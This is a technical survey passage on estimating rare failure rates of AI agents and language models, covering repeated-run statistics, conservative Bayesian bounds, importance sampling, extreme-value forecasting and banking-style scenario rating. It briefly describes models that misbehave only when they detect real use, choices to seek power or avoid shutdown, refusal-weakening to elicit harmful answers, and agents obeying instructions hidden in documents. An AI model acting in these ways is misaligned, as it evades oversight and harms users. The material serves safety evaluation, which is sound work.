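Suppose a developer runs each of 200 scenarios 50 times and sees no failures. With 10,000 runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. But the later runs of a scenario mostly repeat what the earlier ones showed, and they provide no evidence about situations outside the set. If the agent never confuses two people named Anna, the fiftieth run of that scenario confirms this again but doesn't test whether the agent confuses two files with the same name.

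Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate two sources of variation in an agent's average score. Scenarios differ in difficulty, with variance σ_b², and runs of the same scenario differ from one another, with variance σ_w². For *s* scenarios run *m* times each, the variance of the average is:

σ_b² / *s* + σ_w² / (*s* × *m*)

Extra runs shrink only the second term. The intraclass correlation, ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²), is the share of total variance that comes from differences between scenarios. Substituting it into the formula shows that the variance is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what *s* × *m* independent runs would give. Statisticians call this factor the design effect.

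With 50 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 10,000 runs are then equivalent to about 640 independent ones, and the zero-failure bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.47%. The developer could have learned much more by spreading the same number of runs over more scenarios.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | Zero-failure bound |
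|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 15.7 | 640 | 0.47% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.7 | 2,700 | 0.11% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 2.2 | 4,500 | 0.07% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |

The design effect describes the variance of an average, so using it for a zero-failure bound is only an approximation, though a simple case suggests it is reasonable. Suppose the agent is safe in most scenarios but fails 30% of the time in a few bad ones, which produces a correlation of about 0.3. Fifty runs of a bad scenario would almost certainly include a failure, so the clean result shows that almost certainly none of the 200 scenarios is bad. By the rule of three, fewer than 1.5% of all such scenarios are bad, which puts the overall failure rate below 30% of 1.5%, or 0.45%. If failure rates instead vary smoothly from scenario to scenario, the bound can be lower, such as about 0.2% under the beta-binomial model, a common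 choice for such data.

The developer can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because both variances are zero. The estimate has to come from other data, such as an earlier version of the agent that did fail, or a milder and more common failure of the same kind. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) estimates the correlation from repeated agent runs and corrects the variance between scenarios for the noise left in each scenario's average.

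Mustahsan and colleagues measured the correlation on GAIA, a test of assistant tasks that often require tools. It ranged from 0.304 for OpenAI's GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. At 0.774, the 10,000 runs would be equivalent to about 260 independent runs, and the bound would be 1.2%. These correlations are for task success, but rare failures may cluster more or less strongly. A developer without better data should report the bound for several correlations, including the worst case of 1, where the runs are equivalent to 200 independent runs and the bound is 1.5%.

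This problem is easy to overlook. Mustahsan and colleagues give a confidence interval formula that divides by the total number of runs, as if all were independent, although they warn elsewhere against pooling runs in this way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Correct intervals would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

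Different scenarios can be related too. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, tripled once he accounted for questions sharing a passage, so the test gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. Paraphrases of one scenario are related in the same way, which is why *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit when calculating uncertainty.

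Repeated runs are still useful up to a point, and Miller advises repeating each question until run-to-run noise is small compared with the differences between questions. He also warns against reducing that noise by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. An agent that picks the wrong Anna in 3% of ordinary runs might never do so at temperature zero, so testing at that setting would not measure how often it fails in ordinary use.

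### Comparing two rounds

Suppose 200 scenarios are each run once per round, and 30 fail in the first round and 22 in the second. The failure rate has fallen from 15% to 11%. A test that treats the rounds as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.23, meaning that if nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would arise about 23% of the time.

The developer can make a better comparison because both rounds used the same scenarios. Of the 200 scenarios, 18 failed both rounds, 166 passed both, 12 went from fail to pass, and 4 went from pass to fail. If the new version is neither better nor worse, each of the 16 changes is equally likely to go either way. The probability of 4 or fewer going from pass to fail is then the probability of 4 or fewer heads in 16 fair coin tosses, which is 2,517/65,536, or 3.8%. Doubling it to allow for a change in the opposite direction gives an exact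 two-sided p-value of about 0.077. This is suggestive but above the usual threshold of 0.05. A split of 13 to 3 would have given 0.021.

With so few changes, the choice of method can determine whether the result is significant. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a version of this test, McNemar's test with a chi-squared approximation, which gives a p-value of 0.080 for the same data. Miller's formula for paired differences, which assumes a large number of questions, gives about 0.04. A developer who chose between them after seeing the results could choose whether to report the improvement as significant, so the method belongs in the plan alongside the failure rule.

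When each scenario has many runs, almost every scenario's failure count will change a little between rounds. The developer should calculate the change in failure rate for each scenario, average the changes, and base the standard error on the number of scenarios. If the scenario rates vary equally in both rounds and have a correlation of *r* between rounds, this pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − *r*. Averaging repeated runs also reduces the standard error. For two models compared on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4% with pairing alone and 1 to 2% when the evaluator also averages repeated answers.

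Some scenarios will give different results in two rounds even if the agent hasn't changed. A scenario that the agent fails half the time has a 50% chance of giving different results in two single runs, so 32 such scenarios would produce about 16 changes by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* checks for this by comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If a developer's procedure often finds a "change" between two rounds of the same agent, something other than the agent is affecting the scores.

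### False alarms when tracking many failures

Developers rarely track only one kind of failure. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour across three model releases, which gave them 60 pairs of predicted and observed frequencies. If a developer tests each of 20 categories for a change at the 0.05 level and nothing has changed, it should expect about one false alarm per round, or three over three rounds. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% in a single round and 95% over three.

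The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 60 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. In a paired comparison, a category with 11 changed scenarios could not meet this threshold even if all 11 had become worse; at least 12 would have to become worse. This strictness is dangerous in a safety case because missing an increase in a serious failure can do more harm than a false alarm.

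A second test is often a better safeguard. The developer can keep 0.05 as the threshold for flagging a category, then rerun the flagged categories on fresh scenarios and judge them by the new results alone. If the second test uses the same threshold, one false alarm per round becomes one in about twenty rounds. Some real changes will not show up again, so the developer should make the second test large enough to detect the smallest increase it needs to catch. It should also report how many categories it tested, since one alarm among 60 categories is much weaker evidence than one alarm when only one category was tested.

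### Adding prior belief conservatively

Most developers cannot carry out 300,000 independent runs for every claim, but they usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results. It normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could defend one in detail. When a test has few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on the details of the prior.

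Zhao, Salako and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some demanding target ε, and a floor below which the rate cannot lie. Many prior distributions fit these statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. If the developer wants to claim a rate below *p* and has seen no failures, the worst case places probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above *p*. Solving for the number of failure-free runs needed to reach a confidence of *c* gives approximately:

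*n* ≈ ln[ *c*(1 − θ) / ((1 − *c*)θ) ] / (*p* − ε)

Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 runs, and its target was once in 10 million.

| Prior belief that the agent meets the target | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 520,000 |
| 50% | 297,000 |
| 90% | 75,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows how strongly the amount of testing needed depends on the prior. A developer who is already 95% sure that the agent is a hundred times better than the claim needs no test to be 95% sure of the claim. For cars, the same formula produces the paper's figures of 69 million miles with a prior belief of 90% and 476 million with a prior belief of 10%, compared with 275 million under the rule of three.

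Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing a belief of 90% on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, particularly the share that later proved free of dangerous faults. They have in mind simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. A filter that blocks every attachment from a certain folder might qualify, but a language model that decides which files are confidential would not. Confidence in software has also often been misplaced. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, give the example of early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

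The method also prevents the developer from claiming a failure rate below ε, however long the agent runs without failing, because the developer stated no belief about lower rates. It can also require more testing after a failure than a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. After one death, supporting a bound of about four deaths per billion miles takes 3.88 billion miles with this method and 1.15 billion with a uniform prior.

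Developers replace AI models often, so they will want to count evidence from earlier versions. Zhao, Salako and colleagues extend the method to this case by accounting for the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version drove the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch. The 80% requirement is so high because the strong prior belief applied only to the old version, and an 80% belief that the new one is no worse is a weak substitute.

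### Confidence bootstrapping

A developer can ask whether the system will get through the next stage of deployment without a failure, instead of estimating a failure rate. In what Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping" (unrelated to the statistical resampling method), the developer starts with a small deployment that prior evidence supports and uses each failure-free period to justify a longer or larger one.

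The simplest version requires a prior probability that the system can never produce the failure. Failure-free operation makes it less likely that the system has a fault that would cause frequent failures. As before, the calculation uses the least favourable distribution for the remaining probability. To be 95% confident of another failure-free period as long as the last, a developer must start out 82% confident that the failure rate is zero. For a period five times as long, the prior must be 92%, and for one a hundred times as long, about 95%, so almost all of the confidence comes from the prior. Without any prior belief in a zero rate, a failure-free record supports only weak predictions. Under a uniform prior, 100,000 failure-free tasks give a 50% chance of completing another 100,000 without a failure, and 95% confidence for only about the next 5,000.

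Growth in use shortens the future period that a failure-free record can support. With a constant number of vehicles and a prior of 92%, one failure-free year supports five more. If the fleet grows at a steady rate, that year supports only about another year and a half, because later years contain more driving. An AI service can grow much faster than a fleet of cars, and if its use doubles every month, the same prior never supports more than about two and a half months ahead, no matter how long the failure-free record is.

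The argument also requires that the system and its use stay the same, which Bishop and colleagues consider realistic for a machine in a mine but not for cars under rapid development. A general-purpose agent is more like the cars in this respect. Bishop and colleagues also accept that a zero failure rate is generally not credible for complex systems that rely on machine learning, and propose replacing it with a belief that the rate is below some very small value. That value then limits how good the prediction can be, even after a billion failure-free operations.

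A single failure invalidates the argument because it shows that the failure rate isn't zero. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early in a deployment, when a failure would be alarming. But an agent with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in its first 10,000, and their method gives no way to tell this bad luck from a worse agent.

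### Objections to treating all use alike

The methods above pool results from all operating conditions into one count. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects that such "black-box" estimates ignore the conditions in which the miles were driven. A million easy motorway miles would reveal little about how a car handles snow in a city. He instead weights the accident rate in each driving condition by that condition's share of use, and treats both the rates and the shares as uncertain.

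In an invented example, five cars drive 500 miles without an accident. The black-box estimate improves, but Popov's estimate of the average accident rate rises from about 2.3 to 2.5 per 1,000 miles. This happens because the cars drove about a quarter of their miles in the most dangerous condition, which raises that condition's expected share in his model from 10% to 23%. If the shares had stayed fixed, the rate would have fallen to about 2.0. Test miles should change the operational profile only if they represent real use, so a developer who chose the test scenarios deliberately should not update the profile from them.

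Popov also argues that conservative Bayesian inference may not be conservative, though one of his comparisons seems to contain an error. For the conservative method, he reports 92.6% confidence that the accident rate is below 3 per 1,000 miles, which is higher than the 91.2% from a complete black-box prior. By the theorem, the conservative answer must be the lowest that fits the stated belief, so it cannot be higher. His calculation takes an 82% prior belief in a rate below 3 per 1,000 and applies it to a rate of 1 per 1,000. When the belief is applied to 3 per 1,000 instead, the conservative answer is 82%. That is still above the 76% from Popov's own model, so his main objection still holds. The method finds the worst case only among black-box models, and a model that separates the conditions can give a worse one.

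He also finds the method too sensitive to failures. After two accidents in 500 miles, the confidence it gives that the rate is below 1 per 1,000 falls to about one in a million, compared with 2% in his model. Much of this fall comes from the assumed floor on the accident rate. Raising the floor from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would make that confidence about a hundred times higher, although 500 miles of driving could not show which floor is right.

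A developer can meet Popov's first objection by estimating the failure rate separately for each stratum of use, but this gives a weaker bound. Suppose it divides use into ten strata, tests them in proportion to use, and sees no failures. Each stratum's bound is 3 divided by its number of runs, and the weighted sum of the ten bounds is 30/*n*, compared with 3/*n* when the runs are pooled. The weighted sum is too cautious as a 95% bound, because all ten rates are unlikely to be at their upper limits together. The pooled bound is valid if the runs are a random sample of future use, but it can be far too low if the mix of use changes.

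## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

Even a large test can miss a failure that will happen many times in use. If an agent fails once in ten million conversations, a test of one million has about a 90% chance of containing no failures, but a service that handles a billion conversations would produce about 100 failures. If the test contained none, the developer could conclude from the rule of three only that the frequency is probably below 3 in a million, thirty times the true figure.

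To learn more from the same number of runs, the developer can use importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the test and then corrects the estimate for that change. Alternatively, it can measure how close each run came to failing and extrapolate from the closest ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses extrapolation because deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. This concern is greater for an agent with working tools than for a model that only writes text.

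### Importance sampling

To apply importance sampling to a model's responses, the tester draws them from a distribution *q* in which failures are common, and weights each failure by its probability under the original distribution *p* relative to *q*:

estimated failure probability = (1/*k*) × Σ [*p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)] × *h*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *k* is the number of responses, and *h*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if response *x*ᵢ is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The tester can calculate the weights because a language model assigns a probability to every response it could write.

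Suppose an agent leaks a confidential file in 10 of every million responses to a certain request. In 2 of them it attaches the file, and in 8 it pastes the text into a message. The developer, who doesn't know these figures, alters a copy of the model so that it attaches the file 4% of the time and pastes the text 16% of the time. Every leak is 20,000 times as likely in the copy, so each one gets a weight of 1/20,000. A sample of 1,000 responses from the copy would contain about 200 leaks, which gives an estimate of 200 / (1,000 × 20,000), or 10 in a million. The standard error is about 6% of the estimate. Sampling the original model would take about 25 million responses to be as precise.

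Now suppose the alteration makes the copy attach the file 20% of the time but leaves pasting at 8 in a million. A sample of 1,000 responses would almost certainly contain no pasted text, and the developer would estimate 2 leaks in a million, a fifth of the true rate. The standard error would still look small. About one sample in 125 would include a response with pasted text, which would have a weight of 1 and raise the estimate to about 1,000 in a million. The estimates would therefore be correct on average, even though almost all of them would be too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage".

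A related method has the same weakness. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, blends a model with a second one in which the failure is common, measures the failure rate at several blends, and extends the trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs. The post measures success by AUROC, which depends on how well the estimates rank cases, so a good score doesn't show that the estimated frequencies are right. A commenter pointed out that if the second model insults people with "numbskull" and the original would use "buffoon", the trend would cover only "numbskull".

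Other methods sample only from the original model and need no altered copy. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically shift their sampling towards unfinished responses that seem likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A similar technique, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one response in ten reaches a first warning level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on, then one in a million reaches the sixth, and a few hundred runs per level are enough to estimate each step. Both methods depend on a warning signal that rises before the failure, so they would help little with a failure that comes without warning.

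### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure can be rare because few inputs trigger it, or because the model seldom produces it even on inputs that can trigger it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the first kind. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, that always output their most likely next token (a word or part of a word). A "failure" meant outputting one particular token. The inputs were random strings from eight distributions, such as fragments of Python code or Spanish words. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution and model to establish the true frequencies, then selected tokens with frequencies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could call the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

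Two of the methods used importance sampling. One changed the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token raised the target's score, and worked better on the smaller models. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could find tokens that had an effect only in combination. It worked better on the larger models.

A third method recorded the model's activations on ordinary inputs instead of looking for failing ones. It split each activation into two parts and combined every first part with every second part as if they were independent. This turned 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

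In Wu and Hilton's comparison, importance sampling often found no failing input for the rarest targets and returned zero, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined at zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true frequencies, which a developer would not know. Parulekar and Liu use a measure that can score zeros without this adjustment. Their own method, a form of multilevel splitting, beat the recombination method on two of the three models when over- and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An overestimate is usually the safer error in a safety case, but a method that overestimates on toy models may not do so on a large one.

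Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a single token is an unrealistic example of a failure, and that real inputs are not strings of independent tokens. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) study a more realistic case, estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed request. They put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, without wording designed to defeat their safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most likely next token. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

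To make harmful answers more common, Angell and colleagues weakened the part of each model's activations associated with refusing. Weakening it too much makes the importance weights vary wildly, because the altered model becomes too unlike the original. They therefore blended the altered model with the original or let it write only the beginning of each answer, and they chose the settings using a tenth of the requests. Their estimates from 1,000 answers per request mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. On two of the models, they also estimated rates of flattery and invented facts, and importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size.

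The baseline limits what this agreement can show. If 1 of 10,000 ordinary answers is harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests whose baseline contained no harmful answers. The evidence therefore supports the method for rates down to around 1 in 10,000, but the method also produces estimates such as 5 in a trillion, which are too small to check with 10,000 ordinary answers.

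Even a precise estimate for one request may also not hold for similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 of the requests. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. If people used all 25 rewordings equally often, the worst one alone would bring the average chance of a harmful answer above 1%.

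The method has three practical limits. It requires access to the model's weights, which most outside assessors lack. It also counts whatever the judge model flags, so a judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would hide a true frequency of 1 in a million. Finally, Angell and colleagues tested only single answers. They propose extending the method to conversations by multiplying the weights from each turn, but errors in coverage would compound, so an error of a factor of two per turn would grow to a factor of about a trillion over 40 turns.

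### Forecasting from near-failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger deployment. They begin by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would almost always pass a single run, but it is 100,000 times more likely to produce the behaviour than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

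They then convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that the maxima of many different distributions approach one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel form. If so, the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed a score, *S*(ψ), is close to a straight line for high scores:

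log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score that one query in *n* will exceed, they set *S* to 1/*n*, which gives ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. They then convert this score back into a probability.

The line implies that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and the fitted line gives a probability of 10⁻⁸ for the top 1 in 100 and 10⁻⁶ for the top 1 in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast multiplies it by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase in queries.

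| One query in | Exponent | Elicitation probability exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |
| 10 million | 1.9 | 1 in 80 |

In a test whose riskiest query fails about once in a million tries, the developer would almost certainly see no failures. Yet the forecast is that 10 million queries will include one that fails about once in 80 tries. The failure probabilities of all 10 million queries add up to about 0.3 expected failures, or roughly one failure per 33 million queries. The riskiest of the 10 million contributes less than a tenth of this total, and the many queries with lower probabilities contribute the rest.

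Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, generating up to 100,000 queries for each. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

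The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which is much larger than one would expect from these percentages. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its estimates were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

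A safety case usually needs a failure frequency rather than the worst query. Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, when that share was too small for the test to measure reliably. Their average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about six, compared with 3.7 orders for the bell-curve forecasts. When they forecast the chance of at least one failure in a deployment of up to 500,000 queries, the error was 1.3 orders.

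Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted any that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, so few samples cannot distinguish probabilities far below 1%, which probably limited how much the values could differ.

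Jones and colleagues also gave a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and varied the instructions that assigned its role. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 on questions where no tested instruction had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, which are the cases where a developer would need a forecast. As they acknowledge, answers to such questions may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

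### When the extrapolation fails

The forecast requires the tail of the scores to stay straight well beyond the test data. Jones and colleagues found this roughly true for many topics but not all, over at most three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from a test of a million queries to a deployment of ten billion would span four orders of magnitude. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but checking it on billions of queries was too expensive.

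Schwarzer and Niekum separate the forecast's error into parts. One is noise from fitting a line to only ten points, which makes the forecast too high on average even when the tail is straight. This fits the finding that only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low. Another part comes from curvature in the tail, which makes the forecast too high if high scores become rare faster than the line predicts and too low if they become rare more slowly.

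Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, they measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, selected to show a large error, the forecast extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 and was too low by a factor of about 60. They had split the prompts at random, so a change in users' behaviour can't explain the error. These results are stronger evidence about ordinary use than those from the generated queries, and they weaken the case for relying on the forecast's tendency to err on the high side.

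A developer with a million scored queries can check the line by fitting it to a random thousand and seeing how well it predicts the highest scores among the rest. Accurate predictions would support using the method to extrapolate from a thousand queries to a million, but would not guarantee that it works from a million to a billion.

The tested queries must also resemble future ones. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same source and did not study changes in use, though they note that attackers may adapt to the model. In the example above, if users asked the riskiest kinds of query ten times as often, a deployment of 10 million queries would include as many of them as a deployment of 100 million would have before the change. The highest probability would then be about 1 in 27 instead of 1 in 80. The rewordings that Angell and colleagues tested suggest that even a change in phrasing could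 have a much larger effect.

Angell and colleagues report accurate predictions of worst-case risk on "unseen" queries, but this is weak support. They split 7,725 rewordings at random and used 30% to predict the other 70%. Each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request appeared in both groups, and the experiment tested new wordings of familiar requests. The predicted group was also only slightly more than twice the size of the group used to predict it.

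The hardest problem for extrapolation is a kind of failure that didn't appear in the test. Suppose that one query in 10,000 comes in an unusual format that makes the agent fail half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no query in that format, in which case the fitted line would describe only the other queries. In a deployment of 10 million queries, the format would cause about 500 failures, compared with the forecast of 0.3. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no method can forecast such failures from common inputs alone if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones.

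They propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" and a large "deployment", and penalise the model for errors in forecasting the deployment from the test. To discourage the model from becoming more predictable by becoming more dangerous, they apply only changes that would lower an input's risk score. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, the typical reduction for one small model was a factor of 3.3. The large training set presumably has to include some of the rare inputs, so the method offers less protection against kinds of failure that nobody anticipated.

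Importance sampling also misses kinds of failure that the altered model almost never produces. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that searching for bad inputs can never give confidence that a system will not behave catastrophically, because there are too many inputs to search. The organisation therefore wants methods that estimate the probability of such behaviour without finding an example. To show why this could be possible, Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

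Wu and Hilton also consider a model that misbehaves only when it detects signs that it is in real use. They suggest estimating its failure probability over a distribution broad enough to give every input it could receive in deployment at least a tiny probability. They did not test this idea. Of the methods they did test, recombination came closest to not needing a failing example, but it did worse than importance sampling even on their small models.

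## Methods borrowed from banking and nuclear power

Importance sampling and extrapolation require running the system, but nobody can stage a fraud large enough to ruin a bank or an accident that melts a reactor core, and few such events have happened. Banks instead ask experts how often a described event would happen and how much it would cost. Nuclear engineers divide an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each step from more common events, and multiply the probabilities. AI developers can use both methods, but both industries have found that the results can be misleading.

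### Rating scenarios in a workshop

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failures of processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, used to let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed against this risk, an option called the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA). While the rules were still in draft, a group of ten financial institutions coordinated by Dresdner Bank proposed building such a model around expert ratings (Scenario-based AMA working group, 2003). The group argued that a bank could not judge its risk from past losses alone, because the causes of losses keep changing.

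In the group's procedure, experts first list the resources whose failure would hurt the bank, such as staff, computer systems and controls. They turn these into classes of scenario, such as an IT breakdown, and write specific "what-if" questions for each part of the bank. An AI developer could do the same with a class such as "the agent obeys an instruction hidden in a document". The question for the accounts department might then be what happens if a supplier's invoice contains such an instruction.

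The experts then rate how often each scenario would occur and how much it would cost, giving a typical value and an upper bound for both. They rely on loss records where the records are good and the business has changed little, and on judgement elsewhere. Other staff check the ratings against audit findings and actual losses. The group illustrates the ratings with three IT scenarios, without naming a currency:

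| IT scenario | Typical frequency | Upper bound | Typical loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 50 | 300 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 250 | 700 |

The group averages the typical values in these ratings to get a mean frequency of 4 and a mean loss of 200. Its standard deviations, 2 and 233, match half the average gap between the typical values and the upper bounds. A computer then simulates many possible years. For each year, it draws a number of events, draws a loss for each event, and adds up the losses. The bank can use the simulated totals to estimate how much capital would cover, for example, 99% of years.

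A developer who copies this example should change the averaging. If the three scenarios are different events and the frequencies are yearly, the bank should expect 12 events a year with a total loss of 3,100, but multiplying the two averages gives only 800. The group's second example, on failures of controls, includes a scenario with a typical loss of 400 and an upper bound of 100, even though the heading describes the data as already cleaned. If the bound should have been 1,000, the standard deviation for that class would be 275 instead of 125. A reviewer could catch such mistakes by checking that every upper bound exceeds the typical loss.

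### Exposure, occurrence and impact

Early workshops gave reviewers little to check. In *Industrialising the challenge process*, a sponsored interview, Nedim Baruh of JPMorganChase recalls that experts sat in a room and mainly estimated how large a loss would be. Validation teams later began to ask what would cause a billion-dollar loss, which could not be determined from an overall estimate.

Patrick Naim, whose company Elseware sells this kind of modelling, describes a method that divides each scenario into three parts. Exposure is the number of things the event could affect, such as people, systems or transactions. Occurrence is the probability that the event affects one of them, and impact is the cost when it does. Suppose an agent works on 400 client projects a year, each with a 0.5% chance of a leak that would cost $20,000. The company should expect two leaks a year, at a total cost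 of $40,000. A reviewer can check the number of projects against company records and the chance of a leak against scenario tests, and can ask the legal department about the cost of each leak.

Naim stresses that the units of exposure must be independent, which is often hard to arrange. His example is cyber risk, which a bank cannot assess one workstation at a time. In the agent example, if the projects are independent, the company will have at least one leak in most years, and the chance of ten or more in a year is below 1 in 20,000. Suppose instead that all the projects share one address book, which has a 0.5% chance of being corrupted each year, and that every project leaks if it is corrupted and none leaks otherwise. The expected number is still two a year, but the company would have no leaks in 199 years out of 200 and 400 leaks in the other. The unit of exposure should then be the address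 book.

Baruh says that this method still relies on expert judgement for many of its inputs, and that it is hard to show those inputs are sound when the event almost never happens. Naim warns against false precision and recommends aiming for reasonable orders of magnitude.

### Biases in the ratings

*What insurers can learn from banks on scenario analysis for op risk* lists overconfidence, mistaken beliefs about how events are linked, and anchoring on the previous year's assessment among the ways experts can misjudge rare events. Anchoring is a particular problem for repeated rounds. If an expert gives the same rating twice, the risk may be unchanged, or the expert may have remembered the old answer. A repeated scenario test of an AI agent, by contrast, measures the failure rate from new runs. Asking experts for a new rating before showing them the old one reduces anchoring.

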